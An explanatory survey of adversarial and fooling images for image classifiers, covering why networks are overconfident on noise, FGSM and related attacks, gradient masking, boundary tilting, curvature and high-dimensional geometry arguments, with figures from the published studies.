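Goodfellow and colleagues thought it was unnecessary to evolve the images, at least for small datasets. They tested MNIST classifiers on 10,000 images of noise, drawing each of the 784 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. The table below shows the results. A maxout network has units that output the largest of several weighted sums. Softmax regression is a linear model with no hidden layers. A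 radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by its distance from stored points.

| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate output per class | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 made errors on 93.4% of similar noise. Softmax regression also fails on most of the noise, so depth is not the cause.

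However, the MNIST noise images are not valid pictures, because only about a third of values drawn this way fall between 0 and 1. Their typical L2 norm is √784 = 28, the same as that of an all-white picture and the largest a valid MNIST picture can have. This may partly explain why the MNIST networks of Hein and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, tested on noise within the valid range, were so much less confident.

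Noise also lands in only a few classes. About half of the CIFAR-10 network's false positives were "frog", and none were "airplane" or "truck". To get a chosen class i, Goodfellow and colleagues took a noise image x and added a single gradient step:

x + ε × (gradient of p(y = i | x) with respect to x)

One step reached 50% confidence every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average. When a step fails, the attacker draws new noise and tries again, so a few attempts are usually enough to produce any class. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the success rate to fall on datasets with more classes, because a step towards one class can accidentally raise confidence in another.

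### Why confidence grows far from the data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues, that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%, is easiest to see with a single input number x. Suppose the training examples of class A lie between 0 and 1 and those of class B between 2 and 3. A small network with two ReLUs might learn this gap between the logits of B and A:

gap(x) = −2 + 4 max(0, x − 1) − 3 max(0, x − 2)

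Below x = 1, both ReLUs output zero, so the gap is −2 and the network assigns A 88% confidence. Between 1 and 2, the gap rises from −2 to 2. Above 2, the second ReLU cancels most of that slope, and the gap equals x. The training data ends at x = 3, where confidence in B is 95%, but confidence keeps rising beyond it, to 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10.

More ReLUs would add bends to the line, but it stays straight after the last one, so the gap grows without limit unless the line is flat there. The left side of this example is flat, which is the theorem's exception for classes with identical weights. Confidence there stays at 88%, even at x = −1,000.

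An RBF network behaves differently. With one training example of each class, at 0.5 and 2.5, the logits could be 3 exp(−(x − 0.5)²) for A and 3 exp(−(x − 2.5)²) for B. These are two bumps that die away on both sides. At x = 10 both logits are practically zero, and each class gets 50%. Hein and colleagues proved a general version. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

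r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

Here γ sets how quickly the bumps fall, and α is the largest total difference between the bump heights of any two classes. In the example, γ = 1 and α = 6, so ε = 0.01 gives r = 2.4. Any input further than 2.4 from both examples gets a probability between 49% and 51% for each class.

In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, the RBF network also had low confidence on real test digits, averaging only 60.6%. RBF units respond to one particular spot in the input space and work poorly on digits that are shifted or otherwise transformed. The team tried deeper networks with similar units, but every version that resisted attack fitted even its training data poorly.

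Adjusting a ReLU network's output afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Dividing all logits by a constant, known as temperature scaling, lowers confidence everywhere, but the gap between logits grows without limit and eventually outgrows any constant. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't work either, because the network is most confident on these inputs.

### Adding a class for fooling images

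Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on MNIST to put patterned fooling images in a class of their own, but this didn't stop new images from fooling them. They added an eleventh class with 6,000 fooling images, trained a new network, evolved new images against it, added 1,000 of those to the class and repeated the process. Over 15 rounds, the median confidence for the new fooling images never fell below 72%. In the last round it was 99.15%, although the eleventh class by then made up a quarter of the training set.

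On ImageNet, retraining the network once with 9,000 fooling images as an added class lowered the median confidence for fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network labelled real photographs as accurately as the original. This worked only when the added class was about seven times larger than the others. On MNIST, making the added class larger than the others had no such effect.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are themselves smooth strokes on a plain background. A further test supports this explanation. When they gave the new ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the "fooling" class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of pattern-producing networks rather than to detect pictures that show none of its known classes. The drop to 11.7% therefore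 shows protection against one way of making images, and that protection may not extend to others.

Gupta and colleagues tested the remedy more widely, on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and relates them to one another). They also added a much simpler attack, SPOOF. It starts with a black image, then 50,000 times sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random level and keeps the change if the target class's probability rises. The table gives the median confidence before and after adding a class of fooling images.

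| Network | Patterned images | Raw pixels | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91% → 84% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 97% → 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 52% → 60% | 80% → 3% | 98% → 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79% → 75% | 99.5% → 99.95% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

The only large improvement is ResNet-50's on raw pixels. The comparison is not quite fair to the remedy, because SPOOF got 150,000 tries against the retrained networks, three times as many as before. Gupta and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, while Nguyen and colleagues spent ten days training a complete new network. This probably explains why the patterned images, which Nguyen's retrained AlexNet mostly resisted, still fooled Gupta's retrained networks.

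Another approach is to keep the original classes and train the network to be unsure. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, but noise plus one gradient step still fooled it. Hein and colleagues found the same and went further. Half of their training images were noise, for which the network had to spread its probability evenly. In a second version, called adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), the program first searched around each noise image, within a max norm of 0.3, for the change that most raised the confidence, and trained on the result. These are the average confidences of their CIFAR-10 networks:

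| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ACET did not reduce accuracy, and it improved resistance to noise designed to fool the network. It did not help with photographs of unfamiliar objects, which look too much like the training images. The theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET. Scaling up noise still brought the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45. Few of these images still received high confidence once their pixel values were clipped to the valid range.

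### Newer classifiers and detectors

More accurate networks are not harder to fool. When Gupta and colleagues tested AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, ViT-B/16 was generally the easiest to fool. The SPOOF attack raised its median confidence to 95% after 13,700 tries and to 99.6% by the end, changing only 3.6% of the pixels, though ResNet-50 needed changes to only 1.25%. The attack failed for some classes on the two convolutional networks, so the medians overstate its success there. Mean confidence was 75% for AlexNet and 80% for ResNet-50, compared with 99.4% for ViT-B/16. The test is recent, but all three designs date from 2020 or earlier.

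Much current work leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, a score meant to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The simplest such score is the classifier's own confidence. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a confidence threshold that passes 95% of familiar pictures also passes 51% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over three test sets. Flaws in the test sets explain part of that 51%. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected samples from such sets and found that a quarter of the pictures in Textures, one of the three, contained an ImageNet object. But only 2.5% of the plant photographs in another of the three did, and 43% of the photographs in that set still passed the threshold.

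Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. No detector was best in every case. Detection improved as the network's accuracy rose to 76%, the level of the standard version, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. The network's confidence also depended partly on whether it had labelled the image correctly. Confidence was higher for an ImageNet photograph than for an unfamiliar picture 91% of the time when the network labelled the photograph correctly, but only 68% of the time when it mislabelled it.

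Detectors can also fail on inputs that look easy to reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including blank black, white and grey ones. The Mahalanobis detector compares the features a network computes for an image with the average features of each class. It was their best detector on photographs when used with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset, and with that network it rejected all the blank images. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it accepted all of them. A detector that used only the classifier's confidence rejected every blank image on both networks.

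That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because SPOOF starts from a black image. The benchmark images were not designed to fool the detector, and images that are designed to do so are much harder to detect. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was more confident about a real photograph than about a noise image in 83% of random pairs. This fell to 3.5% when the noise images were optimised to raise the network's confidence.

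### How much the forced choice explains

One could object that fooling images reveal little about what networks have learned, because a softmax classifier can't answer "none of these" and has to pick the least bad label from a fixed list. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, put people in a similar position. They showed 200 people 48 of the patterned images, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from another image, and asked which one the machine had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When people could choose from all 48 labels, AlexNet's was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, against about 10% by chance. People even did better than chance at matching eight images of coloured static to their labels.

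Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed data from an earlier study and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of images and the design of the experiment, and none for images made by some well-known methods. Even strong agreement about the best label wouldn't justify the probabilities of 99% and more that AlexNet gives such images. Someone who has to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a golden blob may well choose "bagel" without thinking that it is one.

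A softmax forces a network to divide its probability among the classes, but not to put nearly all of it on one. The networks that Hein and colleagues trained on noise had the same ten classes and softmax as the ordinary ones, and their confidence on noise was 10%, the lowest possible. Removing the forced choice still leaves much of the problem. With a separate output for each class, the maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues made errors on 68% of the noise, down from 98%, and the added class on MNIST did not help at all.

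The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which is useful information. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the energy score, a detector that uses this level, missed 38% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 51% for confidence. OpenMax, which adds an estimated probability for "unknown", missed 34%. The forced choice therefore accounts for a fair share of the failures, but not most of them. Nguyen and colleagues put more weight on the way a discriminative classifier divides the whole space of images among its classes, including the vast parts with no training pictures. They suggested that a generative classifier could discount its label wherever p(x) is low.

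## The explanation from linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations work because deep networks are too linear, so a great many tiny effects add up. Early speculation had instead blamed the networks' high nonlinearity.

### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, written w·x. Adding a perturbation η to the picture changes the score by exactly

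w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + w_nη_n

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The attacker does best by changing every value by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each term then equals ε times the size of the weight and nothing cancels. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the total is

shift = ε × m × n

The max norm of the change is ε however many pixels the picture has, but the shift grows with n.

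An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, each value shifts the score by 0.00007, and together they shift it by about 10.5. Suppose the score is the gap between two logits and starts at 3, so the classifier is 95% confident in the right label. The perturbation lowers the gap to −7.5, which makes the classifier 99.9% confident in the wrong label.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.03. This is smaller than the adversarial shift by a factor of √n, here 388, which is why random noise does much less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

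A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if the picture contains much stronger patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. They consider the response a mistake because an ordinary image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier shouldn't react to changes below that size.

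Extending this argument from linear classifiers to deep networks takes one more premise, that engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts. ReLUs and maxout units are linear except at the points where they switch. Older networks used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens out (saturates) at both ends, but engineers tuned them to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle. Engineers made these choices because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

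### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is almost linear around a picture, the input gradient g plays the part of the weights, and a small change η raises the loss by about g·η. Under a max-norm budget of ε, each term g_iη_i is largest when η_i is ε times the sign of g_i. The best perturbation is therefore

η = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_n|). For a gradient of (0.5, −2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.01, the perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the predicted rise is 0.026. The third value changes as much as the second, although it hardly affects the loss, because changing it costs nothing under the max norm.

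This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient calculation, while the L-BFGS search needs many. FGSM produced the picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon".

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results:

| Classifier | Pictures | Budget | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
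| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, and it misclassified 1.6% of the 3s and 7s without an attack. FGSM is exact for this model because the loss depends on the picture only through w·x. No other change within the budget increases the loss more. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to pictures rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with budgets on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

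The MNIST budget is far larger than the smallest difference an image file can store, so the argument about discarded differences doesn't cover it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits.

They took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that networks behave linearly. They also examined the linearity directly by moving one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotting the ten logits. The plots were mostly straight with a few bends, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. This is better evidence than the error rates, though it comes from only one image and one direction.

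### Radial basis functions and ease of training

If linearity is the problem, a classifier without it should do better. An obvious candidate is the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response fades with distance from its stored points. At a budget of 0.25, FGSM made a shallow RBF network mislabel 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered test digits. (A ten-way softmax can't go below 10%, so this network must have scored each class separately.)

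Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. The term overstates the resistance of a classifier that gets more than half the digits wrong, and low confidence only helps if the system may decline to answer. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) uses RBF units in the last layer of a deep network, with a threshold for rejecting inputs, and reports resistance to several attacks.

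Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that ease of training conflicts with robustness, since nearly linear models are easy to train and easy to fool. They failed to train deep RBF-like networks that both resisted attack and fitted the data. This failure is consistent with their conclusion, but it may only show that nobody had yet found the right training method.

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) seemed to avoid the tension. Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks whose units operate in the flat, saturated parts of their response curves, which makes the networks highly nonlinear. They reported strong resistance to FGSM and some resistance to iterative attacks.

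Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a small saturated sigmoid network of this kind. It kept 96.6% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. But for 97.9% of the pictures, every entry of the computed gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM had not changed them. They then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with slightly less steep sigmoids and used it to attack the original, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. Researchers call this gradient masking, where the defence hides the useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they could not be sure that Nayebi and Ganguli's networks failed for the same reason.

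### Whether more pixels make things worse

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the dot-product argument. The shift ε × m × n grows with n, but so does the ordinary score w·x, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between the two, which determines whether the label flips, therefore stays constant.

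They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, with a little added noise. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with the widest possible margin, on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

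In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected the original argument in another way. Engineers usually start training with random weights whose typical size is 1/√n, because this keeps the score about the same size for any number of inputs. With weights of that size, the aligned shift is about ε × √n, so vulnerability grows with √n. For an ImageNet picture and a budget of 0.007, the shift is 2.7 instead of 10.5, while the ordinary score is typically no larger than about 1. The team proved this growth for many standard architectures before training and found experimentally that it persists after training, though strong enough penalties on the gradient remove it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also reports experimental evidence that vulnerability rises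 with input dimension.

The two results are consistent because more pixels make a classifier more vulnerable only if its weights don't match the visible difference between the classes. The SVM's weights on MNIST look like the average 3 minus the average 7, so for a real digit the terms of w·x mostly add up, and the score grows with n, as the attacker's shift does. If the weights look like noise, the terms mostly cancel and the score grows only with √n, so the attacker gains an advantage as pictures get larger.

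### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, and people can't tell which class that picture belongs to either. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity in a high-dimensional space is not enough to produce adversarial examples.

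Their own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so they occupy something like a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet and still tilt until it is almost parallel to the sheet. Ordinary pictures lie on the sheet, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

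In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. Yet the distance from a typical point to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt, which falls from 0.99 to 0.16, so perturbations a sixth as long are enough to change the label. They compare classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each picture the label of the class whose average is closer. When a classifier's boundary passes midway between the two averages, their measure of how strong its adversarial examples are is the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier.

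Overfitting can cause the tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white pictures with pure noise, an SVM that was allowed some training errors stayed within 3° of the nearest-centroid classifier. An SVM that had to fit every training picture tilted 87° to do so. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those for deep networks. On the 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4° to 83° as they relaxed the penalty on large weights, and test error was lowest at an intermediate angle.

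They suspect that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same thing, but did not test any. The experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues partly support them. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but it severely damaged robustness. Because test accuracy improved, this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. The networks may have been relying on directions in which the data vary little but which carry some useful information. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

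Boundary tilting is partly compatible with the linear explanation. Both allow a completely flat boundary to have adversarial examples, so both reject the idea that extreme nonlinearity is necessary. Tilting adds a condition on where the boundary lies relative to the data, which Goodfellow and colleagues left out.

### Why one step works on random networks

FGSM succeeds when the loss is high enough after one step in the direction of the gradient's signs. This can happen even if the loss is strongly curved, so FGSM's success doesn't by itself show that a network is linear. For networks with random weights, though, there is now a proof that linearity is the reason FGSM succeeds.

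Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) × [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)]

Here k is the number of hidden units, the weights w and signs a are random, and ψ is a ReLU or a smooth function. The label is the sign of f(x). For an image of length √n, the team showed that f(x) typically has size about 1 and that its gradient has length about 1. The gradient hardly changes unless the image moves a distance comparable to √n. Over shorter distances f is nearly linear, so a single step of length about 1 changes f by about 1 and flips the label.

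Such a step is about 1/√n of the picture's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.26% for an ImageNet picture. The search method DeepFool needed changes of 3.0% and 0.19% on a network trained on each dataset. The theorem does not specify a constant factor, so the close match may be luck, but the order of magnitude is right.

The proof requires that the number of hidden units isn't exponentially large. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed that limit and extended the result to networks with more layers. They needed f to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the picture. The linear explanation accounts both for why adversarial examples are common and for why a single gradient step finds them. Montanari and Wu point out that geometric arguments about high-dimensional spaces can explain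 only the first.

But random networks are untrained, and training could make them more curved. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients differ greatly in size between test and training pictures. They suggest that networks may revert to their untrained behaviour away from the training data, which would make the theorems more relevant to trained networks.

### How curved trained networks are

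If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst possible change, and taking more steps would not help. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compared FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each and moving the image back inside the budget whenever it leaves. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 4/255, then trained it for 20 more passes on adversarial examples and attacked it again. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

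| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After training on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The ordinary network is not linear at this scale. One step causes slightly more than half the damage, and the rest requires further steps that follow the curvature. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, by contrast, found that the linear term dominated in their experiments, so curvature probably varies with the network and the allowed perturbation size.

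The robust network behaves much more like the linear model, since extra steps hardly help the attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed this by measuring curvature, or how fast the gradient changes, around 100 test pictures. The ordinary network's curvature was concentrated in a few directions and dropped sharply after training on adversarial examples.

They also worked out why curvature helps an attacker. Suppose the loss must rise by c to flip the label, and that it has a slope of g and an upward curvature of ν in the direction of attack. The distance required is

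(g/ν) × [√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1]

With c and g both equal to 1, a straight slope needs a distance of 1. A curvature of 4 reduces this to 0.5, and a curvature of 12 reduces it to 0.33.

To test whether flatness causes robustness or merely comes with it, the team trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, a network trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. Reducing curvature therefore provides most of the benefit of adversarial training, although it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.9% to 81.2%.

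### Straight but shallow

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present this as contradicting the claim that networks are too linear. The two claims conflict less than they suggest, because a linear function can be steep or shallow.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, separate the two properties. They define γ as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and the straight-line prediction from the gradient. For any change δ within the budget,

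|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ

The first term on the right measures steepness and the second measures bending. If both are small, no attack within the budget can raise the loss much. The dot-product argument concerns the first term, which can be large even when γ is zero. The robust networks have small values of both.

The curvature results are compatible with what Goodfellow and colleagues wanted. They complained that a linear model can't be constant around each training picture and also give different pictures different outputs. A network that does both is nonlinear over long distances but flat close to each picture, and a flat function is linear with zero slope. The results do contradict a cruder reading of the theory, that making a network less linear around its data should make it safer.

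Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with different numbers of steps. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. With one or two steps it was around 10, enough to change the probability of the correct label by a factor of more than 20,000. The networks trained with one or two steps resist weak attacks because the gradient at the picture no longer points towards the adversarial examples. This is gradient masking again, and a penalty on γ and on steepness prevents it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty for the same reason.

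The accuracy lost to FGSM is therefore a poor measure of linearity, but researchers still use it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on altering pictures so that networks can't learn from them, treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a more linear network. By that measure, the network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained on adversarial examples became less linear, but direct measurement showed that it became more linear.

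### Boundaries in many directions

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists local linearity as one of several proposed mechanisms and argues instead that the set of images a network confidently assigns to each class is far too large.

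The most detailed recent measurements, by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, bear more directly on the linear explanation. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly. The changes to the pictures were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction for an ordinary network, but became noticeable at about the twentieth for a network trained on adversarial examples.

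This supports the claim of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of isolated pockets. But it also shows that the boundaries between classes can't be flat. A CIFAR-10 picture has at most nine other classes around it, so if each boundary were a single flat surface, an exact search of this kind would find at most nine directions. Any further direction would run parallel to all the boundaries. Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundaries bent much more in the directions their search had found than in random ones, and that training on adversarial examples reduced the bending. The training method affected the shape of the boundary far more than the network's architecture or accuracy did.

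## The explanation from high-dimensional geometry

A rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If the data fill such a space, any classifier that misclassifies even a small share of inputs has errors close to most of the inputs it classifies correctly. This applies whether or not the classifier is linear, so a more nonlinear network would be just as vulnerable. The argument relies on a strong assumption about the data, and most of the dispute is over whether real images satisfy it.

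### Concentration of measure

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, and each input is a list of n numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With n = 1, the errors might be the largest 1% of numbers, which are those above 2.33. Half of all numbers are below 0, so half are more than 2.33 away from the nearest error. This is a large distance, since about two thirds of the numbers lie between −1 and 1.

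Now suppose n is 150,528, as for an ImageNet picture, and the classifier fails whenever the first number exceeds 2.33. The other numbers make no difference, so half of all inputs still lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of an error. But a typical input has a length of √150,528, or about 388, and 2.33 is only 0.6% of that. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that isn't very small.

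Putting the errors somewhere else can't increase the distance. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, among all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the least probability close to it. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal number is below a. If the errors have probability Φ(a), the probability that an input lies within η of an error is at least

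Φ(a + η)

For an error rate of 1%, a is −2.33. Half of all inputs then lie within η = 2.33 of an error, since Φ(0) is 50%, and 99% lie within 4.65. Other arrangements of the errors put them closer to typical inputs. If the classifier fails on the longest 1% of inputs, for example, half of all inputs lie within about 1.65 of an error, because lengths hardly vary in this space. Greater accuracy increases the distance only slowly. Even with one error in a million, the best arrangement leaves half of all inputs within 4.75 of an error, which is only 1.2% of the typical length.

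A linear classifier for two classes has a flat boundary, so its errors on each class fill a half-space. For a given error rate on such data, that arrangement is the least vulnerable to small perturbations.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applied the inequality to copies of a single photograph with Gaussian noise added, a case where the Gaussian assumption holds exactly. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a network mislabels 1% of the copies, at least half of them lie within 2.33σ of an error. If the boundary is also flat, the clean photograph is exactly 2.33σ from the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 picture and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while the noisy copies are about 5.5 from the clean photograph.

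Real networks came close to this prediction. In one case, noisy copies of a panda photograph were about 31 away from the original, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 from the original, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another wrong label, "indri", was only 0.024 away. Adversarial examples are therefore roughly as close as one would expect from how often a network mislabels noisy pictures. This does not explain why networks make those mistakes.

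### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on an artificial problem with a known answer. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

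They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, moving each point back onto its sphere after every step so its correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, though that doesn't prove there were none.

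A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors everywhere. It squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up, so after a rotation of the coordinates its boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The network classifies every point correctly only if every α lies between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. On a typical point, though, the squared coordinates are all of similar size, so the sum depends mostly on the average α, and values that are too high cancel out values that are too low. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards coordinates whose α is outside this range. After training on a million points, well over half of the α values were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion.

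With unlimited training data, the same network got every value right and had no adversarial examples. But ordinary training doesn't optimize for this. When Gilmer and colleagues started a network from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss, and adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

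Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The proof uses the sphere's own isoperimetric inequality, under which the best place to hide errors is a round cap. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere extends almost to the equator, where most of the surface lies, and the formula gives a distance of about 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were close to this limit. An error rate of one in ten million would allow about 0.23, so the first network, at 0.18, was somewhat worse than the best possible.

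This limit applies only if the classifier makes some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives an almost perfect classifier for the two spheres, even under attack, from a modest amount of data.

### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator produces the images. It turns a list of d standard normal numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The generator must be smooth, so that moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the picture by at most L × t. If no class covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

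1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2)

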